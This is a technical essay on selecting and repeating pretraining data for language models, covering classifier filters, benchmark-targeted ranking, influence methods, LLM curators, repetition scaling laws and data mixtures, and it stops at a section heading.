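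Penedo and colleagues got their examples from a language model instead. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, they had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which left about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The large model processes only the sample, which keeps the method's compute needs low. The method's weakness is that it defines quality as educational value, which puts fiction, conversation and product manuals at a disadvantage however good they are.

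FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both discard about 90% of their text, which is a problem for a developer who needs tens of trillions of tokens. Su and colleagues combined several classifiers, so that a document could qualify in more than one way, and had a model rewrite part of the text. Models trained on their full corpus match those trained on DCLM on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, and the corpus has about four times as many unique tokens of original text. After a trillion tokens of training, a higher-quality subset beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. That subset includes rewritten text, so the classifiers account for only part of the gain.

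Much of the gain from these classifiers is on MMLU. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM's classifier raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1 but raised the average on the other nine benchmarks by less than one point.

Perplexity is another signal that takes little compute. The developer runs a small language model over each document and uses its loss as the score, on the theory that text that is very hard to predict is often garbled. However, some good text is also hard to predict, while repetitive junk is easy. FastText did better than perplexity in DCLM's experiments, although *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) still counts perplexity as a competitive method.

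### Ranking text by similarity to the tests

If developers choose their good examples by looking at benchmark scores, the benchmarks are already the target. Mizrahi and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if they made this explicit. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has five steps:

1. Compute embeddings for more than 14,000 benchmark questions and for a random sample of 10 million web documents.
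2. For each question, rank the 10 million documents by similarity.
3. Give each document the best rank that it has for any question.
4. Train a fastText classifier to separate the top tenth of the sample from the rest, and run it on the whole pool of web text.
5. Keep the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens.

Step 3 ranks a document that is very close to one question above one that is fairly close to all of them. When the researchers used the average over all questions instead, the resulting model's score fell from 62.2 to 58.2. They also tried replacing the ranking with a classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but the model trained on the data it selected scored only 59.7. The two are probably so easy to tell apart that the classifier learns little besides their format.

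A more accurate classifier in step 4 didn't help either. A 302-million-parameter language model reproduced the ranking with 82.4% accuracy, against 75.4% for fastText, but selected slightly worse data. Mizrahi and colleagues have no explanation for this. The result suggests that a developer should judge a filter by training models on its output and give little weight to how well it reproduces its labels.

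The BETR paper fitted scaling curves to more than 500 models, trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs. On DCLM's pool of web text, BETR had a compute multiplier of 1.8 over DCLM's classifier. On the text of Nemotron-CC, it had a multiplier of 2.5 over the same classifier and 2.8 over NVIDIA's own high-quality selection. The benefit varied a lot between tests. Compared with no filtering, BETR was worth 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8 times on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Selection seems to help most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, and less with a skill like interpreting pronouns, which a model can learn from almost any text.

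All these multipliers come from the ten benchmarks that BETR used as targets. The researchers also tested their 7-billion-parameter models on 39 other benchmarks and trained a second BETR model with those 39 as targets.

| Selection from DCLM's pool | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
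| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks gained 1.7 points on them and lost 2.1 on everything else, which is a bad result for a general-purpose model. The loss is easy to miss because the ten cover science, trivia, common sense and language, so they look like a broad sample. Targeting the 39 produced a model about as good as DCLM's on both sets, without anyone having to find good examples by hand. That is useful, but the benefit is far smaller than that of doubling compute.

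The trade-off is extreme when text is selected for a single test. In shorter training runs, a model trained on text selected for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, scored 82.6% on PIQA and 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Selecting for MMLU instead raised the MMLU score to 53.0% and lowered the PIQA score to 74.1%.

A method that searches for text resembling test questions might also select leaked questions. For nearly all the benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues instead searched for text resembling the separate training questions, and they removed web text that shared word sequences with the test questions. Skipping the removal changed the average by only 0.2 points, so exact copies do not explain the gains. Reworded copies could still have remained, as they did in Olmo 3's data. The researchers did not decontaminate Nemotron-CC, the source of their largest multipliers, because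 much of it is rewritten text, in which matching word sequences can't catch copies.

### Estimating a document's influence

Similarity stands in for what the developer really wants to know, which is whether training on a document would lower the loss on some reference text. Influence methods try to estimate this from gradients. The gradient of a document is a list with one number for each parameter, and it gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on that document fastest. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If g_doc is the document's gradient, g_ref is the gradient of the reference text and η is the step size, one step on the document changes the reference loss by approximately

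ΔL_ref ≈ −η × (g_ref · g_doc).

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is positive when the document and the reference text push the parameters in similar directions. Take a model with only two parameters, a reference gradient of (2, 1) and a step size of 0.5:

| Document | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Predicted change in reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
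| A | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.5 |

A developer with room for two documents would take A and B. But if the pool also contains a paraphrase of A with the same gradient, the paraphrase gets the same score as A, and the top two become A and its paraphrase.

This is a bad choice because the formula assumes that the reference gradient stays the same after each step. Suppose the reference loss is ½(x + 2)² + ½(y + 1)², where x and y are the two parameters and both start at 0. The gradient there is (2, 1), as in the table, and the loss is 2.5. Training on A moves x to −1.5 and lowers the loss by 1.875. Adding the paraphrase moves x to −3, past the best value of −2, and the total reduction shrinks to 1.5. Training on A and B instead lowers the loss by 2.375. Steps in a real run are much smaller, so one extra paraphrase does little damage. But the second copy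 is still worth less than the first, and over a long run the waste adds up.

The value of a document therefore depends on what else is in the training set, so a developer can't find the best set by scoring documents individually and picking the highest-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues credit Group-MATES, a 2025 selection method, with emphasising this. An earlier method, MATES, trains a small model to predict each document's influence and updates that model as the main one learns. Group-MATES also accounts for interactions between documents in a group, which reduces the redundancy caused by selecting by individual score.

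Another problem with the simple formula is that updates in large training runs do not follow the gradient exactly. Optimisers such as AdamW divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose gradients for x have typically been ten times as large as those for y. A's gradient of (3, 0) then acts like (0.3, 0), while B's stays at (0, 2). The dot products with the reference gradient become 0.6 and 2, so B now ranks above A.

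OPUS, which Wang and colleagues developed with Alibaba's Qwen team, takes the optimiser into account. At each training step, it estimates the update that each document in a batch of candidates would cause under the optimiser in use, and scores the document by comparing that update with the one that would help most on the reference text. To avoid picking near-copies, it samples documents at random, favouring higher scores, and lowers the scores of candidates similar to those already chosen. Computing a full gradient for each candidate would take about as much compute as training on it, so OPUS compresses the gradients into short summaries and adds only 4.7% to the run's compute.

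A GPT-2 XL model trained on 30 billion tokens from documents selected by OPUS scored an average of 2.2 points higher on ten benchmarks than one trained on the same number of tokens from random documents. The researchers calculate that this is an eightfold reduction in compute. The model trained on selected documents also outperformed one trained on 200 billion unselected tokens. When the researchers continued training Qwen3-8B on a science corpus, using half a billion selected tokens gave better results than using all 3 billion.

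These are large gains for little extra compute, though the from-scratch tests used small models of an old design. OPUS also builds its reference set from web documents that resemble benchmark questions and then measures success on benchmarks, so it may share BETR's weakness on tasks the benchmarks don't cover. Selecting during training also uses up raw text. If the method keeps half of each batch, a run on 30 trillion tokens needs 60 trillion candidates, unless rejected documents are considered again later.

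*DAiSy* (2026) reports that a more recent method of the same kind outperformed OPUS and MATES, and that its advantage remained after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The method also did well when text was scarce or came from many languages, two cases where a fixed ranking by similarity was less reliable. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) is more cautious, noting that influence-based selection has brought both gains and losses. It proposes using influence to discover which properties make text useful, turning them into reusable criteria, and comparing those criteria with cheaper filters at equal total cost, including the cost of the discovery. That seems the right standard, but most published comparisons fall short of it because they leave out the work of developing the method.

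### Language models as curators

A language model can read a page and judge it much as a person would, which avoids the need for a reference gradient or a set of good examples. The obstacle is cost. Reading a token takes a curator with M parameters about 2 × M operations, against the usual 6 × N to train the new model on it. If the curator keeps a fraction k of what it reads and the new model sees the result once, then

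curation cost ÷ training cost = M ÷ (3 × N × k).

For a model the size of Microsoft's, with 35 billion active parameters, and a curator that keeps a tenth of the text, this gives:

| Size of the curator | Extra compute, as a share of training |
|---|---|
| 68 million parameters | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16% |
| 70 billion parameters | 667% |

A curator that also writes a cleaned version of the text takes even more compute, but a developer can reuse the curated corpus for several models.

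*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the text extractor and the quality filter with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either discards the page or turns it into training text. A developer can change the filter by editing the specification, instead of finding new examples and retraining a classifier.

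From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. DCLM's classifier keeps a tenth of the text that reaches it, so switching it off would give only about ten times as many tokens. The rest of the difference must come from text that DCLM lost earlier, during extraction, rule-based filtering or deduplication.

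The additional text did not make the data worse. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the output. On two sets of evaluations, their bits per byte were up to 12.9% lower than those of models trained on either older corpus, which is a very large difference for a change of data. One possible reason is that the older pipelines had removed or damaged some kinds of text that appear in the evaluations, such as code and equations, while the language model kept them intact.

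Running a large model on every page of the web would be far too expensive, so Liang trained a cascade of small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and another with 68 million. In a cascade, the model that needs the least compute usually handles the easy cases, and the others read only what is left. The cascade agrees with the large model on 94.6% of decisions about which pages to keep. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the large model discards, since if it kept one page in ten, a filter that rejected everything would agree with it 90% of the time.

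The training results are better evidence. On the two larger models, the cascade's data lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. Surprisingly, the imitation beat the original. Its speed may be part of the reason, because it can cover much more of the web and so supply more fresh text. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, which is more than half of what Microsoft used for pretraining.

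Keeping or discarding whole pages is wasteful when a good article has a broken table in the middle. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, cut documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and have a model with 1.7 billion parameters decide what each chunk needs. It can drop the chunk, leave it alone or send it through one or more of three operations:

- A model with 0.6 billion parameters deletes worthless lines, such as advertisements and menus.
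- A model with 4 billion parameters repairs tables, formulas, grammar and layout without changing the meaning.
- The same 4-billion-parameter model adds explanations or spells out the reasoning, following instructions that the first model writes for that chunk.

To train the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues had a much larger model propose a plan for each chunk. They then carried out the plan and had the large model check the result. If an operation changed almost nothing, deleted useful lines or kept introducing errors, they removed it from the plan. These checks were needed because the large model's first plan often called for improvements that the small tools could not deliver. The process produced about 300,000 training examples. They deliberately set a low bar for keeping a chunk, because flawed chunks could now be repaired.

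Models trained on DataOrchestra's output had the best average on 11 benchmarks at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The alternatives included the combined rules from C4, Gopher and FineWeb, and methods that apply a single operation to everything. The lead grew with model size, but even the largest run used only 30 billion tokens.

The compute required is a drawback at this scale. By the formula for reading, the 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to read the experiment's 40 billion tokens, before any repairs. That is more than twice the compute used to train the smallest model and about a tenth of that used to train the largest. Huang and colleagues do save compute compared with running every chunk through every operation, but a developer with plenty of raw text would learn more from a comparison with simple filtering at equal total compute.

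### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues, also at Apple, found that developers' usual description of a classifier filter, as a way to find web text that resembles the good set, is wrong or at least incomplete. An earlier version of their paper, from October 2025, was titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different good sets and levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy. If the filter were finding text like the good set, the models should also have become better at predicting the good set. At first they did, but their loss on the good set rose again as the filter became stricter. With two of the good sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

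The reason lies in how a classifier works. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

s = p_good ÷ (p_good + p_web),

where p_good and p_web measure how common that kind of document is in the good set and on the web. Suppose tutorials make up 4% of the good set and 2% of the web, while worked proofs make up 0.5% of the good set and 0.01% of the web. Tutorials score 0.67 and proofs score 0.98. A strict filter keeps the proofs and drops the tutorials, even though tutorials are eight times as common in the good set. A model trained on the result will be bad at predicting tutorials. The same goes for anything else in the good set that is also fairly common on the web, and together such documents can make up much of the good set.

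Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one good set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. So even within the good set, the filter favours whatever is rare on the ordinary web.

They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. If one body of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, models trained on mixtures with less shuffling mostly did better on the more heavily shuffled ones too. Text sorted by a quality classifier showed no such pattern. They conclude that the classifier's score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

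There are still good arguments for filtering. A higher loss on the good set does little harm if the model becomes more useful, since nobody trains a language model to predict OpenHermes. The good set is also uneven, and loss keeps falling on the part most like the benchmarks. In one experiment, a second round of filtering even beat the good set. Nait Saada and colleagues selected the top 20% of a web corpus and treated it as a good set large enough to train on. A model trained on it directly scored 50.1%. When they used it as the example for a new classifier and trained on the top 1% of the web by that classifier's score, the result was 53.8%. They themselves recommend filtering to remove bad text from a large corpus, but advise against using it to select a tiny subset of the best text.

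The test with shuffled words is also very demanding. A filter can be worth using even if it makes the model worse at predicting the spam it removed.

These replies work only if the benchmarks fairly represent what the model is for, and the evidence gives reason to doubt that they do. Most of Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments use a single test of school science. DCLM's classifier helped mainly on MMLU, and BETR's gains on ten benchmarks came with worse performance on 39 others. The most reasonable reading is that classifiers remove junk, which helps with almost everything, but also shift the corpus towards the style and subjects of the tests, which helps with the tests. Measuring loss on a wide range of private text, as Microsoft does, would help to separate these effects, but few of the public comparisons do this.

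A hard cutoff also makes little sense for a score that mixes quality with subject and style, because it can remove whole kinds of text that the developer wanted. Marin's pipeline instead sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, then sets a separate sampling rate for each of the 200 combinations. A recipe or a court ruling is compared only with other documents on its topic, and text in the lower bands can stay in the corpus at a lower rate. Held thinks some of this text is worth having, because much of the text a model is given in use is messy too.

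## How much to throw away, and how often to repeat the rest

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. DCLM's filtered corpus holds about 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer training on 30 trillion tokens from this corpus alone would go through it about eight times. If a looser filter kept eight times as much text, one pass would be enough, but the average page would be worse. The right choice depends on how much worse the extra pages are and how quickly text loses value with repetition.

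### What a repeated token is worth

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the web corpus C4, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They then fitted this law:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as all the passes together. R* is a fitted constant of about 15, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. For small R, D′ is close to the number of tokens processed. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches 16 × U, so under this law repetition can't make a corpus worth more than 16 times its size.

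Microsoft AI had 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics and went through them 5.28 times on average, so R is 4.28. The exponential is e^(−4.28/15) ≈ 0.752, and

D′ = 0.3 + 0.3 × 15 × (1 − 0.752) ≈ 1.42 trillion tokens.

The run processed 0.3 × 5.28 ≈ 1.58 trillion tokens of mathematics, so the repeated data was worth about 90% of the same amount of fresh text. That is a small loss, given how hard it would be to find another 1.3 trillion tokens of good mathematics. The law gives these values for other numbers of passes:

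| Passes | Equivalent passes' worth of fresh text | Value relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 32 | 14.1 | 44% |
| 64 | 15.8 | 25% |

This is the source of the common advice that repeated data is almost as good as new data for up to four epochs. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. Muennighoff and colleagues call such differences negligible and found no significant effect on benchmarks. But developers who compare corpora to the third decimal place of the loss would notice a 0.5% difference.

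Developers who are short of English text can add code as well as repeat the text they have. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the English text with Python code, scores on English tasks did not fall.

### When repetition does harm

Under the repetition law, an extra pass over the data may stop helping, but it never raises the loss. In practice, memorisation can raise a model's loss on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this, for instance, in runs of 44 epochs, where the measured loss was much higher than their formula predicted.

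Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

The first three terms are the usual scaling law for a model with N parameters, and they count repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term is the penalty for repetition, where P is a fitted constant. This penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or if there is half as much unique text. A more flexible version of the formula fits better, and in that version each further pass does more damage than the one before.

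This changes the recommended use of compute when text is scarce. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best model under Muennighoff's law has 950 million parameters and is trained for seven passes over the data. Under the new law, it has 2.2 billion parameters and is trained for three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), at 17.7 against 19.3.

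All these models were dense. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed and varying how many were unique. Dense models got slightly worse at eight passes over the data, while mixture-of-experts models got noticeably worse at four. By 32 passes the mixture-of-experts models, which usually do better, had fallen behind the dense ones. The damage depended on total parameters, including those a given token does not use. A likely reason is that the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert sees much the same small slice of the text on every pass and specialises too closely in it.

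The 90% for Microsoft's mathematics is therefore probably optimistic. Its model has about a trillion parameters in total, and 5.28 passes is beyond the point where repetition began to harm the small mixture-of-experts models. Repetition may do less damage here than in those experiments, though, because Microsoft trains with strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's output and greatly reduced overfitting in the tests by Jha and colleagues. Mathematics was also only 5.4% of the mixture. When Jha and colleagues diluted repeated academic papers with web text that the model saw only once, repeating the papers did less harm. Dilution did not help with repeated code, and they did not test mathematics separately.

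*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) did test mathematics, mixed with general web text. The best number of repetitions was higher for longer training runs and lower for larger mathematics collections, and smaller models tolerated more repetition. The constant of 15 is therefore best treated as a starting point for dense models. No comparable constant exists yet for a mixture-of-experts model the size of Microsoft's.

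### Why the best filter depends on compute

If repeated text loses value, a filter that is best for a short run may be too strict for a long one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter called LAION kept the best tenth. When the models processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then the filtered run had used each pair about 35 times, and the unfiltered run three or four times.

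Goyal and colleagues also divided the pool into tenths by quality and measured how quickly each lost value with repetition. After four passes over the best tenth, another pass over it was worth less than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth. For one quality ranking, their fitted curves predicted that the best choice was the top 10% of the pool for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for up to 350 million and the top 30% for longer runs. They conclude that nobody can choose a filter well without knowing the training budget.

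The principle should carry over to text, but the numbers may not. CLIP compares every image with other captions as well as its own, so a pool ten times as large allows a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the reversal might therefore come later with a larger pool.

For language models the evidence is mixed. In the BETR experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of text to keep also grew with training compute, C. It grew in proportion to C^0.25 on Nemotron-CC and to C^0.14 on a corpus built with RefinedWeb's rules. At 10²³ FLOPs, the fitted best share was the top 30% of the first corpus and the top 10% of the second. Extended to Microsoft's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the fits would give about 85% and 18%, which is too wide a range to be much use. Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar tests with classifier filters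 and found no clear trend once they allowed for random variation. They suspect that the BETR result depends on extrapolation.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for strict filtering. It compares text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules to DCLM's corpus, which is roughly the best tenth of that text. Ten passes over the small corpus gave better benchmark scores than one pass over the large one across a wide range of compute budgets.

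The result required increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, with the number of passes. In models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, going from one pass over DCLM's text to ten lowered the benchmark score from 0.550 to 0.489 at the default setting. Doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523. Training on more tokens per parameter also made the strict corpus more competitive, which is encouraging for developers who train far past the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

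Fang and colleagues expect this to stop working when text is much scarcer than compute. Many passes over DCLM's corpus would then do worse than a few passes over the looser one. Jha and colleagues found such a case in small models, where one pass over unfiltered web text beat 32 passes over DCLM's selection. They expect a filter of intermediate strictness to beat both.

These findings are compatible. With a suitable recipe, strictly filtered text did better than less strictly filtered text at ten passes, but it did worse at 32 passes in one study and at about 35 in another. The point where it loses its advantage varies with the model and the filter, but is probably between ten and about 35 passes for many small models, and earlier for very large or sparse ones.

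### The case for no filter at all

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ask which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is unlimited, and conclude that it is best not to filter the data at all. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that simple methods that can make use of more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human design.

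They started with DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens, the text extracted from Common Crawl up to the end of 2022. They could not train on all of it, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered those, which kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered sets realistic. They trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, making as many passes over the data as needed and tuning the weight decay for each model. They scored each model by its average loss on three kinds of text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts. All three are much cleaner than the raw web, so the test did not favour unfiltered data.

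On the smallest pool they compared no filter with five filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| Common words: at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Gopher's rules against repetitive text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include the three above | 13% | 87 million |
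| DCLM's full pipeline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

Filtering was clearly better for the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. Even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking the first four filtered sets. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text overtook all five filtered sets after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. The unfiltered pool was the worst choice at low compute, but the best result, a loss of 3.37, came from training a model with 1 billion parameters on it.

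DCLM's filtered text still did worse than the pool when Mohri and colleagues increased it from 14 million tokens to 100 million, given a large enough model and enough training. The larger amount, which is more than RefinedWeb's rules had left, addresses the objection that 14 million tokens is too little to train on. Benchmark scores were noisier than the losses but showed roughly the same pattern.

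### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool to see how much bad text a model can tolerate. The first was documents strung together from 10,000 invented words, each made of three to eight random letters. The second was extra web pages with the words on each page shuffled. In the most extreme case, there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

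Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. The harm from random strings mostly shrank as models grew. The model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, except in the most extreme case, where it was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France", "capital" and "Paris" are related if they appear on the same page in any order.

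One lasting drawback of shuffled text was that the model got worse at predicting the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the rest will be shuffled. Further into the document, the preceding words make this clear, and the advantage returns.

A small mathematical model shows why size matters. Suppose the data comes from several tasks, each with its own simple linear rule for turning inputs into outputs, and the inputs of different tasks do not overlap. The learner is a product of two matrices with rank r, which limits it to r independent rules. The lowest error it can reach is

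noise + σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + …,

where the σ² terms measure how much each independent rule contributes to the data, from largest to smallest. Suppose there are two equally strong rules with unrelated outputs, and 80% of the data is junk and 20% is useful. The squared values are then 0.8 and 0.2. A learner with rank 1 picks up the junk rule and leaves an error of 0.2, all of it on the useful data, so removing the junk would help a great deal. A learner with rank 2 picks up both rules, and filtering gains nothing.

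This explains why junk might be harmless to a large model, but not why junk would help. The theory assumes unlimited data, whereas the unfiltered pool seems to help by providing more text when text is limited.

### How much compute it would take

The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. Mohri and colleagues measured how much training on unfiltered text a model needed to beat the best result it could reach with any amount of training on RefinedWeb's selection. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. On the largest pool, a model with 80 million parameters never beat its best result on the filtered text.

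They extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The largest training run they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times less, and they cite a forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will use about 10²⁹. Microsoft's run was about 160,000 times too small.

The agreement between the two methods is limited support for the estimate, because they describe very different training runs. Under the usual approximation that training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, the first method implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that makes about 42 passes over the pool. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both methods also extend a trend from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. The estimate is good evidence that filtering still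 helps today, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Mohri and colleagues list several limits of their work. They trained only dense models on plain web text, without using synthetic data, weighting some sources more heavily or saving the best text for the end of training. Synthetic data could postpone the crossover by making the good text last longer. Mixture-of-experts models might make it come sooner, since repetition hurts them more, though Mohri and colleagues worry that they may be less stable on bad text.

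Small samples also contain fewer duplicates than large ones. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of DCLM's filtered text when it came from a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% when it came from 20 times as many files. Much of the extra text in the full pool would therefore be more copies of the same pages. The pool also contains little AI-written text, because it ends in 2022.

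The main exception to their conclusion is false text that looks just like true text. A large model can learn to treat shuffled pages as a separate kind of document, but it has no such clue if many ordinary-looking pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, and suppose a filter keeps a fraction c of the correct statements and w of the false ones. In a simplified model, filtering lowers the loss on that answer by

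−log(p + (1 − p) × w/c).

If 90% of the statements in the text are correct, and the filter keeps half of the correct ones and a tenth of the false ones, the loss falls by 0.08. If the filter keeps both at the same rate, the loss doesn't change, and if it removes correct statements more often than false ones, the loss rises. A filter that judges style may well not lower the loss at all.

To see how common false text is, they searched the pool for pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects and had a language model classify each page. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Results for the other three subjects were similar or better. This was a brief check on academic subjects, and the result may not hold for topics such as health scams or politics, where people have reasons to publish falsehoods.

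### Choosing a threshold

A developer can start by working out how many passes a strict filter would require:

passes = tokens the run will take from this source ÷ unique tokens left after filtering.

Developers need to calculate the number of passes separately for each source. A run of 30 trillion tokens of web text would need eight passes over DCLM's corpus. But general web text made up only 4.5 trillion tokens of Microsoft's run, which would need 1.2 passes. A developer with a lot of code and other material can therefore filter web text much more strictly than the total length of the run suggests.

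The evidence supports roughly this rule of thumb:

- **Up to about four passes:** keep the strict filter, since repetition costs little.
- **Four to ten passes:** test looser filters. A dense model with stronger weight decay may still do best on the strict selection, while a large mixture-of-experts model is more likely to need extra text.
- **More than ten passes:** loosen the filter until the number falls, or find another source.

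Suppose the run takes 30 trillion tokens from a cleaned web pool of 31 trillion, which is about what RefinedWeb's rules would leave of DCLM's pool. To stay within four passes, the developer has to keep at least 30 ÷ (4 × 31), or about 24%, of the pool. For a run of 3 trillion tokens, keeping 2.4% would be enough, but such a strict filter may be unwise because the documents a classifier ranks highest can cover a narrow range.

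Tests of the threshold should repeat data as many times as the full run does, as Microsoft's ladder runs do. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) shows the error that can result otherwise, in experiments on how much Wikipedia text to include in a mixture. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a test with a sixteenth of the final training tokens missed the best share by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the test used a smaller sample of Wikipedia to match the number of repetitions, it came within 0.10.

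The documents that are kept can also be repeated different numbers of times. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a pool too small for the run. Showing each document about three times gave an average score of 40.4. Giving the best-rated documents up to five copies and the others fewer raised it to 41.2. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work once the documents have been rated.

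## Setting the mixture and the order of the data

Filters and repetition limits determine how much usable text each source can supply. The developer then has to divide the training run's fixed number of tokens among the sources, so every extra token of code replaces a token of something else. The resulting shares are called the data mixture, and they can greatly affect a model's performance. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models with a billion parameters each on different mixtures of the same 17 sources. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the worst model scored 18.9% and the best 33.5%.

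Developers cannot try every mixture. Just ten sources, with shares set in steps of 10%, allow 92,378 mixtures, and Microsoft AI has hundreds of sources.

The aims of a data mixture also conflict. Microsoft trained 183 models of three sizes on 61 mixtures of web pages, code and other text. Among the mixtures that did best on web text and code, a lower loss on one came with a higher loss on the other. Developers therefore have to decide how much weight to give each ability. Microsoft does this with a weighted target, half of which is coding.

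A source's value also depends on the rest of the mixture. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats choosing the proportions as a classical statistics problem, in which the ingredients of a recipe must add up to 100%. Raising one share lowers others, so an experiment can only show whether a source is better than the text it displaces. Two collections of physics papers may largely substitute for each other, while a set of textbooks may make the papers easier to learn from. When Microsoft looked at which sources lowered the loss on graduate-level physics, PDFs and web pages about science and mathematics clearly helped, while general web text and additional code made little difference.

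### Predicting a good mixture from small models

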